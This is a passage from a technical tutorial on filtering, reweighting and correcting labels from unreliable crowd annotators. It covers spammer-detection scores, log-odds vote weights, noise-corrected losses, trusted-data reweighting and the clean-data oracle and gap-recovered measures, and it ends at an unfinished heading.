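Researchers often test filters on simulated spammers, because few datasets keep the real ones' answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two that still had both the individual answers and the identities of known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. The other dataset is a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of crowd work. The datasets' builders identified the spammers from attention checks, manual review and other records, so a few may be honest people they misclassified.

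Fleisig and colleagues compared three scores for annotators. The first was MACE's estimate of how often an annotator tries to answer correctly, and the second was the annotator's average Cohen's kappa with everyone else. The third came from CrowdTruth, the family of measures that Dumitrache and colleagues use, in a version that gives disagreement less weight on ambiguous items. For each score, they removed the k lowest annotators for different values of k and counted how many annotators they had correctly classified as spammers or honest. They also tested the filters on simulated spammers, who either guessed at random or always gave the dataset's most common answer.

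| Filter | Real spammers, DICES | Real spammers, survey | Simulated guessers | Simulated fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Better than removing nobody, up to about 10% removed | No better | Better on both | Perfect on DICES, no better on the survey |
| Cohen's kappa | Better than removing nobody, up to about 10% removed | No better | Better on both | No better on either |
| CrowdTruth | Soon worse than removing nobody | No better | Better on both | No better on either |

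Removing nobody is a strong baseline because most annotators are honest. It correctly classifies 85% of annotators on DICES and 81% on the survey. A filter beats this baseline only if more than half of the annotators it removes are spammers. On the survey, no filter achieved this at any cut-off.

The best results came from removing only the lowest 2% to 4% of annotators. On DICES that is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in the data. Beyond about 5%, every filter moved the average answer further from that of the honest annotators. The filters also generally narrowed the range of opinion, CrowdTruth most of all.

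The simulations help explain these weak results. All three filters worked well on simulated guessers, but the real spammers rarely behaved like that. Most varied their answers about as much as honest annotators did. The few who stood out varied theirs less, often choosing the same answer again and again. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often, and so scores well on kappa and CrowdTruth.

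MACE can model an annotator who always gives the same answer, so it found every simulated spammer of this kind on DICES. It failed on the survey because the same answer was the most common one for most questions. MACE treated that answer as correct, so the spammers appeared to be right every time.

The results come from only two datasets, both concerning opinions rather than facts, but they are still a good reason to distrust a filter that has only been tested on simulated guessers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the labels, such as time spent on each item, an annotator's acceptance rate in earlier work, and test questions with unambiguous answers.

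### Why filters remove honest dissenters

An agreement score measures how often an annotator matches the others, so honest annotators with a minority view can score low. Suppose 100 honest annotators judge a set of contested comments, and the same 70 call every comment "harmless" while the other 30 call every comment "abusive". Each dissenter agrees with the other annotators about 29% of the time on average. Someone who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time, and someone who presses "harmless" without reading agrees 70% of the time. All 30 dissenters therefore rank below both kinds of spammer. If the developer drops the ten lowest scorers, the share of honest annotators who say "harmless" rises from 70% to 78%.

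The harm from removing annotators who often disagree with the others depends on what the labels are for. If the question is whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else is usually wrong, so removing them does the model little harm. The main exception is an expert who sees something the rest have missed. For surveys and ratings of offensiveness or safety, the spread of opinion is part of what the developer wants to record, so removing dissenters makes the data less accurate even though the remaining annotators agree more.

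Gold questions with clear answers are a safer basis for removing annotators in these tasks. Someone who marks an obvious threat as harmless has probably not read it, and annotators are not penalised for holding a minority view on a contested joke.

### Removing labels instead of people

An annotator can be excellent on one kind of item and poor on another, so removing the annotator discards good labels along with bad ones. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman et al., 2019) was an early attempt to estimate each annotator's reliability item by item. It extends MACE with two small neural networks, one to predict each item's true label and one to predict the probability that a given annotator labels that item correctly.

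Li and colleagues tested removal on 800 pairs of sentences. Annotators had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, and each pair had ten labels from a pool of 164 people. The researchers deleted the label that looked least reliable on each pair, then ran 16 methods for combining labels on the remaining nine. When they chose which labels to delete using their item-by-item score, all 16 methods improved, by a median of 0.7 points of F1. When they used five older models, which scored annotators either overall or class by class, the median gain was 0.3 points or less. Deleting labels based on one model that gave each annotator a single overall score made six of the 16 methods worse.

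Every version of the experiment deleted one label per pair, so the experiment compares ways of scoring labels but doesn't test whether deleting single labels works better than dropping whole annotators. The gains are also small. Majority voting rose from 91.9 to 92.7, a difference of roughly six pairs out of 800.

Liao and colleagues also filter individual labels, but they do so before the labels are collected. Their method uses the image, the annotator and the time on shift to predict whether a planned answer will disagree with the majority, and cancels those most likely to disagree. In simulations on real annotation logs, it cancelled 35% of the planned answers and kept more than 99.9% of the original majority labels. A consistently poor annotator could lose nearly all their tasks without a formal ban. However, the evaluation measures agreement with the original majority vote, so it counts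 reproducing the majority's mistakes as success.

Their theory also shows that pruning can increase error when several annotators label each item. Suppose five people vote on an item and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time. If a filter removes half of the wrong votes and a fifth of the correct ones, the remaining votes are wrong only 13.5% of the time, but there are fewer of them, so the outcome is wrong or tied 8.1% of the time. Breaking ties at random lowers the error to 5.3%, hardly better than keeping all five votes.

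More votes can make up for this. Liao and colleagues prove that planning two extra votes never raises the error if the filter cancels no more than (1 − 2φ(1 − q))/3 of all votes, where φ is the chance that a vote is wrong and q is the share of wrong votes that the filter catches. In this example the filter cancels 26% of votes, which is below the limit of about 27%.

### Signs of a bad cut-off

A cut-off for removing annotators is probably too strict if tightening it keeps reducing the number of labels but no longer lowers the model's error on held-out gold items. Rising agreement among the remaining annotators cannot replace this test.

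Random removal is a useful control. The developer removes the same number of annotators at random, retrains, and repeats this a few times. If removing annotators by score does not produce a better model than removing them at random, the score is not separating good annotators from bad ones.

The developer can also split each annotator's labels into random halves and score each half separately. If the two halves give very different lists of people to drop, the removals depend largely on chance, and the developer can collect more evidence or move the cutoff to a wider gap in the scores. Scores for annotators with very few labels need particular caution because they vary the most and tend to fall at the top or bottom of the ranking.

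Other damage is visible only in a breakdown of the deleted labels. If one annotator supplied most of the night-time photographs, or most of the examples of a rare class, removing that person leaves a gap in the training data that may not show in the overall error rate. If the removed annotators mostly share a language or a work shift, they may have been removed because of the items they received. In opinion tasks, a shift in the average answer, or a narrower spread, suggests that dissenters were removed along with the spammers. Reading a sample of the deleted answers is slow, but it can reveal a thoughtful minority that every agreement score ranked lowest.

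## Reweighting annotators' labels

Removal gives equal weight to every annotator above the cut-off. In the ten-annotator example, a label from a weak annotator (p = 0.6) counts as much as one from a careful annotator (p = 0.9) unless the developer drops the weak annotator. Reweighting lets the developer keep the weak annotator's labels but count them less. The right weights are easiest to work out when several annotators vote on the same item.

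### The best weights for a vote

Suppose two classes are equally common, annotators err independently, and the developer knows each annotator's p. If the truth is "yes", an annotator says "yes" with probability p, and if the truth is "no", with probability 1 − p. Each "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the truth is "yes" by p/(1 − p), and each "no" divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn this into a sum. Each annotator gets the weight

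w = log(p/(1 − p))

and the developer adds the weights of those who said "yes", subtracts the weights of those who said "no", and chooses "yes" if the total is positive. This always selects the more probable answer, so no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

With natural logarithms, an annotator with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and one with p = 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. If the careful annotator says "yes" and four weak ones say "no", the total is 2.20 − 1.62 = 0.58, so the answer is "yes", with a probability of 64%. Six weak annotators would have to agree to overrule the careful one. On this panel of five, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time and a simple majority is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote always follows the careful annotator, but the other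 four still affect how confident the developer should be. If they all agree with the careful annotator, the probability that the answer is right rises to 98%.

The same weights explain why A's vote outweighed B's and C's combined at the end of the Dawid–Skene example. A's reliability of 0.9 gives it a weight of 2.20, and B and C, with reliabilities of 0.7, get 0.85 each.

An annotator who is right with probability p = 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and anyone below 0.5 gets a negative weight. At p = 0.1 the weight is −2.20, so a "no" from this annotator counts toward "yes" as much as a "yes" from an annotator with p = 0.9.

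Berend and Kontorovich also show that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½)w over the annotators. A careful annotator adds 0.88 to Φ and a weak one adds 0.04, so in a large panel a careful annotator contributes as much as about 22 weak ones. That is more than the six needed to overrule a careful annotator, because six weak annotators rarely all agree. The bound is loose for small panels. For the panel of five it is 59%, while the true error rate is 10%.

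When one class is more common, the tally no longer starts at zero. If 94% of items are "yes", it starts at log(0.94/0.06) = 2.75, and a "no" from one careful annotator is not enough to outweigh that. A single p per annotator also becomes misleading, since someone who always presses "yes" would be right 94% of the time and get a weight of 2.75.

Giving "yes" and "no" answers separate weights solves this problem. If α and β are the annotator's accuracy rates on true "yes" and true "no" items, as in the spammer score, a "yes" adds log(α/(1 − β)) to the tally and a "no" subtracts log(β/(1 − α)). For the annotator who always says "yes", α = 1 and β = 0, so each "yes" adds log 1 = 0. The error rate of this more general vote is hard to calculate, and *Aggregation of expert advice, revisited* (Kontorovich, 2024) gave the first useful bounds on it.

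### When the reliabilities are only estimates

An annotator who gets all ten gold questions right has an estimated p of 1 and an infinite weight, so their label would override those of any number of colleagues. Berend and Kontorovich suggest different weights depending on how many gold questions the annotators have answered. If each annotator has answered enough to have made a good number of errors as well as correct answers, the developer can put the estimated p straight into the log-odds formula. Twenty gold questions are too few for someone with p = 0.9, who would miss only two of them on average.

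When there are few test answers, they use the estimated p minus ½ as the weight. This is roughly proportional to the log-odds when p is near ½ and never exceeds ½, but it undervalues very good annotators. The careful annotator's weight is now 0.4, equal to the combined weight of the four weak ones, so the vote that the careful annotator won under log-odds weights becomes a tie.

A Bayesian version avoids the choice between the two. If the developer considers every value of p equally likely before the test, the weight for k correct answers out of m is log((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). The weight is 1.39 for three out of three, 2.40 for ten out of ten and 4.62 for 100 out of 100. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the Bayesian rule is optimal if the prior is right, though they could not calculate how often it errs.

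Practical systems can be much cruder. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes one in which people vote to accept or reject items. Each person's weight lies between zero and a fixed maximum and changes according to how often they agree with the weighted result. Ties go to a human adjudicator. Because no weight can be negative, the system can ignore someone who inverts every answer but cannot use their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

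In that system, the weight of any annotator who agrees with the consensus more than half the time gradually rises to the maximum. A careful annotator and a weak one can therefore get equal weights, and the vote becomes close to a simple majority among annotators who are better than chance. This limits the damage from a bad estimate but loses most of the benefit of log-odds weights.

### Correcting the training loss

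When each item has only one label, there are no votes to combine, so the weights have to be applied during training. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. The simplest form of reweighting multiplies each label's loss by the annotator's weight. This reduces the effect of wrong labels from annotators with low weights, but those labels still train the model towards wrong answers.

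Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, remove that bias by changing the loss itself. For an annotator who is equally reliable on both classes, the corrected loss is

[p · loss(y) − (1 − p) · loss(−y)]/(2p − 1)

where y is the label that the annotator gave and −y is the other label. At p = 0.9 this is 1.125 times the loss on the given label minus 0.125 times the loss on the opposite one. At p = 0.6 the multipliers are 3 and 2. Averaged over the labels that the annotator might have given, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label.

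For example, suppose the truth is "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, so it is 0.22 if the label is "yes" and 1.61 if the label is "no".

| Reliability p | Corrected loss if the annotator says "yes" | If the annotator says "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | (never happens) | 0.22 |
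| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | −2.55 | 4.38 | 0.22 |

The averages are identical, but the individual values are much more spread out at p = 0.6. Their variance is p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)² times the squared difference between the two ordinary losses, so it is about 43 times as large at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.9. At p = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels are random and no correction can recover information from them.

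This extra variance can sharply reduce accuracy when the dataset is small. Natarajan and colleagues tested the corrected loss on 270 heart-disease records. With 20% of the training labels flipped, the model classified 83% of test records correctly. With 40% flipped (p = 0.6), it classified 57% correctly, barely better than the 56% from always choosing the more common class.

Correcting the loss also causes a problem for flexible models. At p = 0.6, the corrected loss for a "yes" label subtracts twice the loss on "no", which grows without limit as the model's predicted probability of "yes" approaches 1. A neural network that memorises its training labels can therefore push the corrected loss towards minus infinity while fitting every wrong label.

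Correction is also sometimes unnecessary. If annotators flip both classes equally often, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. On a two-dimensional test problem, Natarajan and colleagues trained a support vector machine, without correction, on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. Its accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 90.8% when all the labels were correct.

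When annotators' error rates differ by class, training on their labels can shift the model's decision threshold away from one half. If annotators miss 30% of the true "yes" items and wrongly mark 10% of the true "no" items as "yes", a model trained on their labels will answer "yes" only when the true probability of "yes" is above two thirds. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting errors unequally can bring the threshold back to one half. In this example, errors on items labelled "yes" should have a weight of 0.6 and errors on items labelled "no" a weight of 0.4.

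### Combining correction with lower weights

If a developer corrects each annotator's loss and then averages the losses equally, the least reliable annotators contribute most of the variance. *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2019) therefore gives each source its own weight as well as its own correction. The paper derives a bound on the classifier's error and finds the weights that minimise that bound. When an annotator's error rate is the same for both classes, each of their labels should have a weight proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the label is correct.

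In the ten-annotator example, this weighting gives a careful annotator's labels a weight of 0.64, a weak annotator's labels 0.04 and the random annotator's labels 0. The theory covers only annotators who are better than chance, so the developer has to flip the adversarial annotator's labels first. The flipped labels also get a weight of 0.64.

The weak annotators' weight is 16 times smaller, but it applies to labels that correction has already magnified. After both steps, changing a label from "yes" to "no" alters the loss in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for a careful annotator and 0.2 for a weak one. This 4 to 1 ratio is not far from the 5.4 to 1 ratio of the log-odds weights.

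Scott and Zhang illustrate how equal weights can hurt with an example of ten sources of 100 labels each. Nine sources have 1% of their labels wrong and one has 49%. Because that one source is nearly random, equal weights make Scott and Zhang's error bound about 15 times as large as the best weights do. The best weight for it is so small that it practically removes the source.

The same trade-off appears when developers use noisy labels to check a model rather than train it. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study calibration, meaning whether events that a model predicts with 80% probability happen 80% of the time. They convert each annotator's answer into a corrected label. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, a "yes" from an annotator with p = 0.6 becomes 3 and a "no" becomes −2, while for p = 0.9 the values are 1.125 and −0.125. They then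 weight the annotators to minimise the variance of the average corrected label. They also show that collecting more items, averaging the raw answers or taking a majority vote does not generally remove the bias.

A developer can also accept some bias in exchange for less variance. One way is to spread each label over the possible true classes, so that a "yes" from a weak annotator counts as 0.6 of a "yes" and 0.4 of a "no", with no negative terms. Khetan and colleagues, who use this method, report that it works significantly better than the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues. But if a weak annotator labels many items that are truly "yes", the average target is only 0.52, so a model trained to match these targets will give probabilities far too close to 0.5, even if it ranks the classes correctly.

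### Predicting the annotator's answer

Another approach keeps the loss function unchanged and adjusts the model's prediction for each annotator's reliability. If the model gives "yes" a probability f, an annotator with reliability p should say "yes" with probability pf + (1 − p)(1 − f). Training compares this adjusted probability with the annotator's label. The loss is never negative, and the method weights the labels automatically.

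The table gives the pull of a "yes" label on the model, measured as the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds for "yes".

| Annotator | Pull when the model is undecided (f = 0.5) | Pull when the model is 99% sure of "no" (f = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (p = 1) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Careful (p = 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Weak (p = 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Random (p = 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
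| Adversarial (p = 0.1) | −0.40 | −0.01 |

When the model is undecided, a label's pull is proportional to 2p − 1, as it was with correction and reweighting combined. When the model is confident and the label contradicts it, even a careful annotator's label has little effect, because a mistake by the annotator is the more likely explanation. This protects the model from isolated errors, but it also makes a confidently wrong model slow to learn from good labels.

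The values of p can come from any of the estimation methods above, or the model can learn them as it trains. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) learns annotator reliability during training, for language models that choose among K fixed labels. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction, with weight b, and a uniformly random guess, with weight 1 − b. Each annotator has one b between 0 and 1, which training adjusts along with the model. With two classes, b equals 2p − 1.

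The researchers tested REALM on three sets of real crowd labels with widely varying annotators, such as judgements of whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack. It had the highest accuracy in all 12 configurations, on average 2.9 points above the best alternative. The alternatives included majority voting and Dawid–Skene where items had several labels. However, the researchers built each training set from only the best and worst annotators, such as the 150 at each end for the personal-attack data, which makes good and bad annotators easier to tell apart than in an ordinary project. The models were also small, with at most 780 million parameters.

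Since b cannot fall below zero, REALM can at most ignore an adversarial annotator. It also has no outside source of truth, so, like Khetan and colleagues' method, it relies on the model learning something better than the average label.

### Limiting each annotator's influence

The algorithm in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, by Dekel and Shamir, needs no estimate of p. It uses a support vector machine, which assigns each of the m training items an influence on the classifier between 0 and 1/m. Items that the classifier gets right by a comfortable margin have zero influence, so deleting them would not change the classifier. Items it gets wrong have the maximum influence of 1/m.

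If the classifier is mostly right, it disagrees with most of an inverter's labels, so the average influence of those labels is unusually high. Dekel and Shamir therefore train the classifier with one extra constraint for each annotator:

average influence of the annotator's items ≤ average influence of all items + ε/(m√n)

where n is the number of items that the annotator labelled and ε is a setting chosen by the developer. The last term allows for luck. At ε = 1, it is 20% of the maximum influence for an annotator with 25 items and 2% for one with 2,500. With these constraints, training still has a single best solution that standard methods can find.

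The guarantee builds on the earlier bound for training on everyone's labels. If the cap leaves the good annotators alone and everyone labels n items, the limit becomes that bound multiplied by

V/G + εm/(G√n)

where G is the number of good labels and V is the number of good annotators' items that the benchmark classifier does not get right by a wide margin. The multiplier is small when the classes are easy to separate and each annotator labels many items.

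In Dekel and Shamir's example of 1,000 items and 40 annotators, the guarantee is weak. The 93% chance of leaving every good annotator alone assumes ε = 3, which makes the second term 0.8, so the bound is at best a fifth lower than for ordinary training. Dekel and Shamir advise caution about comparing upper bounds, and their experiments are better evidence.

The researchers used about 800,000 Reuters news articles in four broad categories and trained classifiers to tell each pair of categories apart, which made six tasks. For each task, they split the articles at random into training and test halves 40 times and divided the training articles among 100 simulated annotators. Between 5 and 40 annotators inverted every label, and the rest were always right. They measured excess error, meaning the test error beyond that of a standard support vector machine trained on correct labels.

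The capped algorithm did no worse than the standard one on any task, and its advantage grew with the number of inverters. With the most inverters, its excess error on three of the six tasks was about 20% of the standard algorithm's.

Dekel and Shamir also tried a simpler variant that applies the cap during step-by-step training. If an update would give an annotator more than their share of influence, the variant shortens or skips it. With 10 inverters, the variant's excess error was 60% to 70% of the standard method's, but the advantage faded as the number of inverters grew.

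Another test of this variant used 99 annotators who each labelled a single topic, so the kind and number of items differed between annotators. At low to moderate noise, the variant's excess error was often 40% of the standard method's or less. On one task it did slightly worse than the standard method when very few labels were wrong. When more than 35% of labels were flipped, it had no noticeable advantage on any task.

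All the bad annotators in these experiments used the simplest strategy, inverting every label. If a developer could identify them, flipping their labels would recover every correct answer, whereas the cap only limits the harm. But the cap does not require knowing what the bad annotators are doing. Its guarantee does assume that examples are assigned to annotators at random. If an expert receives only borderline cases, the expert's labels will also have high average influence, and the cap will weaken them.

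### Learning the weights from trusted labels

In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) use a small set of items with trustworthy labels to estimate how the other labels go wrong, as one confusion matrix for the whole dataset. They first train a classifier on the untrusted labels to predict the label an annotator would give. They then run it on the trusted items of each class and average its predicted probabilities to get that class's row of the matrix. Finally, they train a new model, passing its predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the untrusted labels. On trusted items, they compare the predictions with the labels directly.

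They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the labels trusted, or about 2,500 images. The figures below are test errors averaged over eleven levels of corruption, from 0% to 100% of the untrusted labels.

| Training method | Random wrong labels | Each class mistaken for one other class |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, no correction | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Trusted labels only | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Correction estimated without trusted labels | 9.1% | 38.6% |
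| Correction estimated from trusted labels | 9.0% | 6.6% |

When the errors were random, the trusted labels hardly improved on a correction estimated without them. They made a large difference when the errors were systematic, because a model can't learn from noisy labels alone that most examples labeled "cat" are dogs. Once the pattern of errors is known, labels that are always wrong in the same way are as useful as correct ones. The method uses one matrix for the whole dataset, but a developer with annotator identifiers and enough labels could estimate one for each annotator.

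Trusted labels can also set a weight for every training item directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMAAA*, used a technique of this kind, published in 2018 by Ren and colleagues. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Take a batch of untrusted items and work out how a small update based on each one would change the model.
2. Measure whether that update would raise or lower the loss on a batch of trusted items.
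3. Give each untrusted item a weight proportional to the reduction it would bring, or zero if it would raise the loss, and scale the weights to sum to one.
4. Update the model with these weights.

The annotator was ChatGPT, which labelled 500 items for each of three language tasks, and 100 human-labelled examples served as the trusted set. Reweighting improved the models on all three tasks, but least on the task where ChatGPT's labels were best. The final models scored higher than ChatGPT itself and higher than models trained on the 100 clean examples alone. Only part of that lead comes from reweighting, because choosing which items to label, instead of picking them at random, added about four points to the average F1 score.

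*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) explains when this kind of reweighting stops working. It analyses very wide neural networks on binary classification and finds three phases of training. Early on, the weights of correctly labelled items rise to one and those of mislabelled items fall to zero. The weights then stay there while the model learns to fit the trusted set. Once it fits that set almost perfectly, mislabelled items can regain weight.

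The signal that sets the weights is proportional to the model's remaining errors on the trusted items, so when those errors are nearly gone, small approximation errors determine the weights instead. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled items drifted slightly above zero late in training. The proof assumes that the network has similar representations for items of the same class but not for items of different classes, so borderline items may behave differently. A developer should watch the loss on the trusted set and consider freezing the weights once the loss levels off.

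Zhang, Holtz and colleagues also propose a method that takes less computation because it avoids the trial updates. It compares each untrusted item with the trusted ones using the features in the model's last hidden layer, and raises the item's weight if its label matches those of the trusted items it resembles. In their tests on artificial and real label noise, this method was consistently more accurate than the other reweighting and selection methods they compared.

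Without trusted labels, many methods use the model's own predictions to correct suspect labels. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li (2026) show how this can fail on CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs, 40% of which human annotators mislabeled. The model had learned the annotators' mistakes, so among the photographs whose labels looked most trustworthy, its proposed labels matched the annotators' 99.7% of the time but were correct only 74.7% of the time.

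Fan and Li score the annotator's label and the model's replacement separately. Many earlier methods use a single score, so a label with a score of 0.2 gives the replacement a weight of 0.8. In Fan and Li's method, a replacement with a confidence score of 0.3 would get a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the item's total weight in training would be 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44 instead of 1. Adding separate scoring to existing methods raised their average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

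## Building a clean-data oracle and reading the gap

A gain of one percentage point can be most of the improvement that better labels could bring on one dataset, but only a small fraction of it on another. The clean-data oracle helps to tell these cases apart. It is the same model trained in the same way on the same items, but with every label correct. Its remaining errors come from the difficulty of the task, the limits of the model or a shortage of data. Any extra errors in a model trained on the annotators' labels come from those labels.

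Suppose one model trained on noisy labels reads 70% of medical scans correctly and another sorts 95% of news articles correctly. If their oracles reach 72% and 99%, bad labels account for 2 of every 30 errors on the scans and 4 of every 5 on the articles. The bad labels therefore do more harm on the articles, even though that model is more accurate.

### Damaging a copy of trusted data

When unreliable annotators are the only source of labels, there is nothing correct to train an oracle on. Researchers therefore start from a dataset whose labels they trust and damage a copy of it:

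1. Split the trusted data into training items and test items, and leave the test labels alone.
2. Divide the training items among simulated annotators and give each annotator a confusion matrix.
3. Copy the training labels and replace each one with a random draw from its annotator's confusion matrix, using the row for the true class.
4. Train the naive baseline and every method under comparison on the damaged copy.
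5. Train the oracle on the undamaged labels, with the same model, the same items and the same effort spent on tuning.
6. Score all the models on the test items, then repeat with new splits and new random draws.

In their Reuters experiments, Dekel and Shamir built 320 damaged training sets this way for each of the six tasks. They note that there are probably more harmful ways to simulate a malicious annotator than inverting every label.

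If the model changes along with the labels, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the labels. Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2016), in *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models*, trained models to recognise 23 conditions, such as pneumonia and kidney stones, in the records of emergency patients. Their noisy labels came from simple rules that mark a condition as present when a certain drug or phrase appears in the record. In the test, the model received all but one of a patient's diagnoses and predicted the missing one. The naive baseline was right 61% of the time, the researchers' method 68% and the oracle 71%.

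They also tested the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, which scored 54%, below the naive baseline. However, that version used a separate classifier for each condition, while the other three modelled all the conditions together, so its low score is weak evidence about how well the loss corrects for bad labels.

Simulated errors can also differ from real ones. *Clean or Annotate* includes both kinds for a sentiment task. With DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, gold labels raised the score by 1.3 points over labels corrupted at random, but by only 0.1 points over labels sampled from real annotators. The two noisy sets may also have contained different numbers of errors. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) adds that results are hard to compare because studies corrupt their data in different ways, and that a synthetic test may favour its designers' own method.

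A few datasets have both trusted labels and real annotators' labels for the same items, so the annotators' errors don't have to be simulated. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected three human labels for every training image in CIFAR-10, which already had clean labels. Between 17% and 18% of single labels were wrong, as were 9% of majority votes. The researchers also built a harder set by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one of the three was wrong, which raised the error rate to 40%. A developer would not encounter that set in practice, because building it requires the true labels.

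### What papers call an oracle

"Oracle", "ceiling" and "upper bound" can refer to several different models. Some papers mean a model trained on all the items with true labels, which is the clean-data oracle. Others mean a model trained only on the good annotators' items, with either true labels or the labels those annotators gave. A paper may also use these terms for a method that trains on the noisy labels but is given every annotator's true reliability.

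The accuracies below are invented. They show how much the choice matters for a method that removes annotators.

| Training data | Accuracy | Reason for the rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All labels (naive baseline) | 80% | |
| Labels left after removal by estimated scores | 86% | The method removed mostly bad labels |
| Labels left after removal with true identities | 88% | No annotator is misjudged |
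| The good annotators' items, relabelled correctly | 90% | Their honest errors are gone |
| All items, labelled correctly | 92% | The removed annotators' items are back |

Removing annotators by their estimated reliability scores gains 6 of the 12 points that separate the naive baseline from the clean-data oracle. Removing exactly the bad annotators would gain 8, so better scores could add at most 2 more. To go further, the developer would have to correct the good annotators' errors or find a use for the discarded items.

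The same 86% is 75% of the possible gain if the reference is perfect removal, 60% if it is the good annotators' items with true labels, and 50% if it is the clean-data oracle. A reader has to check which reference a paper used before comparing its figure with another paper's.

The sizes of the steps also depend on their order. The last two steps in the table each add two points. If the developer instead restored the removed items with correct labels before fixing the good annotators' errors, accuracy might rise from 88% to 91%, and fixing the errors would then add only one point.

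Dekel and Shamir use two of these references in one paper. They use the good annotators' own labels in their bounds and correct labels for every item in their experiments.

A method that knows the true reliabilities has no fixed place in the table. If it reweights labels instead of removing them, it keeps all the items and can use an inverter's answers, so it may do better than perfect removal. Comparing it with the same method using estimated reliabilities shows how much estimation errors reduce performance. For Khetan and colleagues' method, with annotators who were either perfect or guessing, the reduction was very small.

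Halpern and colleagues gave every method, including the naive baseline, the true error rates of their labelling rules. This makes the comparison fair, but a hospital would have to estimate those rates. The researchers expect that labelling a few records by hand would be enough, though they did not test this.

Another variant uses ground truth to remove individual labels. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) trains a larger model on a small model's solutions to reasoning problems. With Llama 2 7B as the small model, the larger model scored 42.4% after training on all the solutions and 54.2% after training on only those with a correct final answer. The paper's own method, which doesn't use the correct answers, reached 53.7%. That is 96% of the gain from filtering with the correct answers, but none of these scores shows how well the larger model would do if it were trained on a correct solution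 to every problem.

### Excess error and gap recovered

Dekel and Shamir compare methods by their excess error. If e₁ is the oracle's error rate, e₂ the naive baseline's and e₃ the method's, then

excess-error ratio = (e₃ − e₁)/(e₂ − e₁)

In the invented example, the three error rates are 8%, 20% and 14%, so the ratio is 6/12 = 0.5. A ratio of 0 means the method matches the oracle, and a ratio above 1 means it does worse than the naive baseline. Dekel and Shamir could use the ratio to compare results across noise levels and across six tasks of differing difficulty.

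Research on language models more often reports the share of the gap that a method closes:

gap recovered = (e₂ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₁) = 1 − (e₃ − e₁)/(e₂ − e₁)

The two measures therefore contain the same information. Where Dekel and Shamir's capped algorithm had 20% of the standard algorithm's excess error, it recovered 80% of the gap.

The second measure, "performance gap recovered", comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. They trained the weak model on correct labels and had it label new items. They then trained a strong model on those labels and compared it with a "ceiling", the same strong model trained on correct labels.

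Their formula starts from a different floor, however. It measures progress from the weak supervisor's own accuracy instead of from a naive baseline:

performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor)/(ceiling − weak supervisor)

Under this definition, ordinary training on the weak labels can recover part of the gap. It typically recovered about half on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and usually about 10% on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same floor.

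If the annotators in the invented example were right 72% of the time, the naive baseline would recover (80 − 72)/(92 − 72) = 40% of the gap by the formula of Burns and colleagues, and removal would recover 70%. Measured from the naive baseline, removal recovers 50%. To convert from the first measure to the second, let n be the naive baseline's score on the formula and m the method's score. The method closes (m − n)/(1 − n) of the remaining gap, which here is 0.3/0.6 = 50%.

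In that paper's best-known result, which used the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, adding a loss term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. After this conversion, the gain is a little under three quarters of what ordinary training had left unrecovered. This figure is approximate because medians across tasks do not convert exactly.

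The share of the gap that a method recovers also depends on how researchers score the models. Halpern and colleagues' method recovered 70% of the gap when the model had to name the missing diagnosis. When they counted an answer as correct if the diagnosis was among the model's top five, the naive baseline scored 85%, the method 92% and the oracle 93%, so the method recovered 88% of the gap.

### When there is hardly any gap

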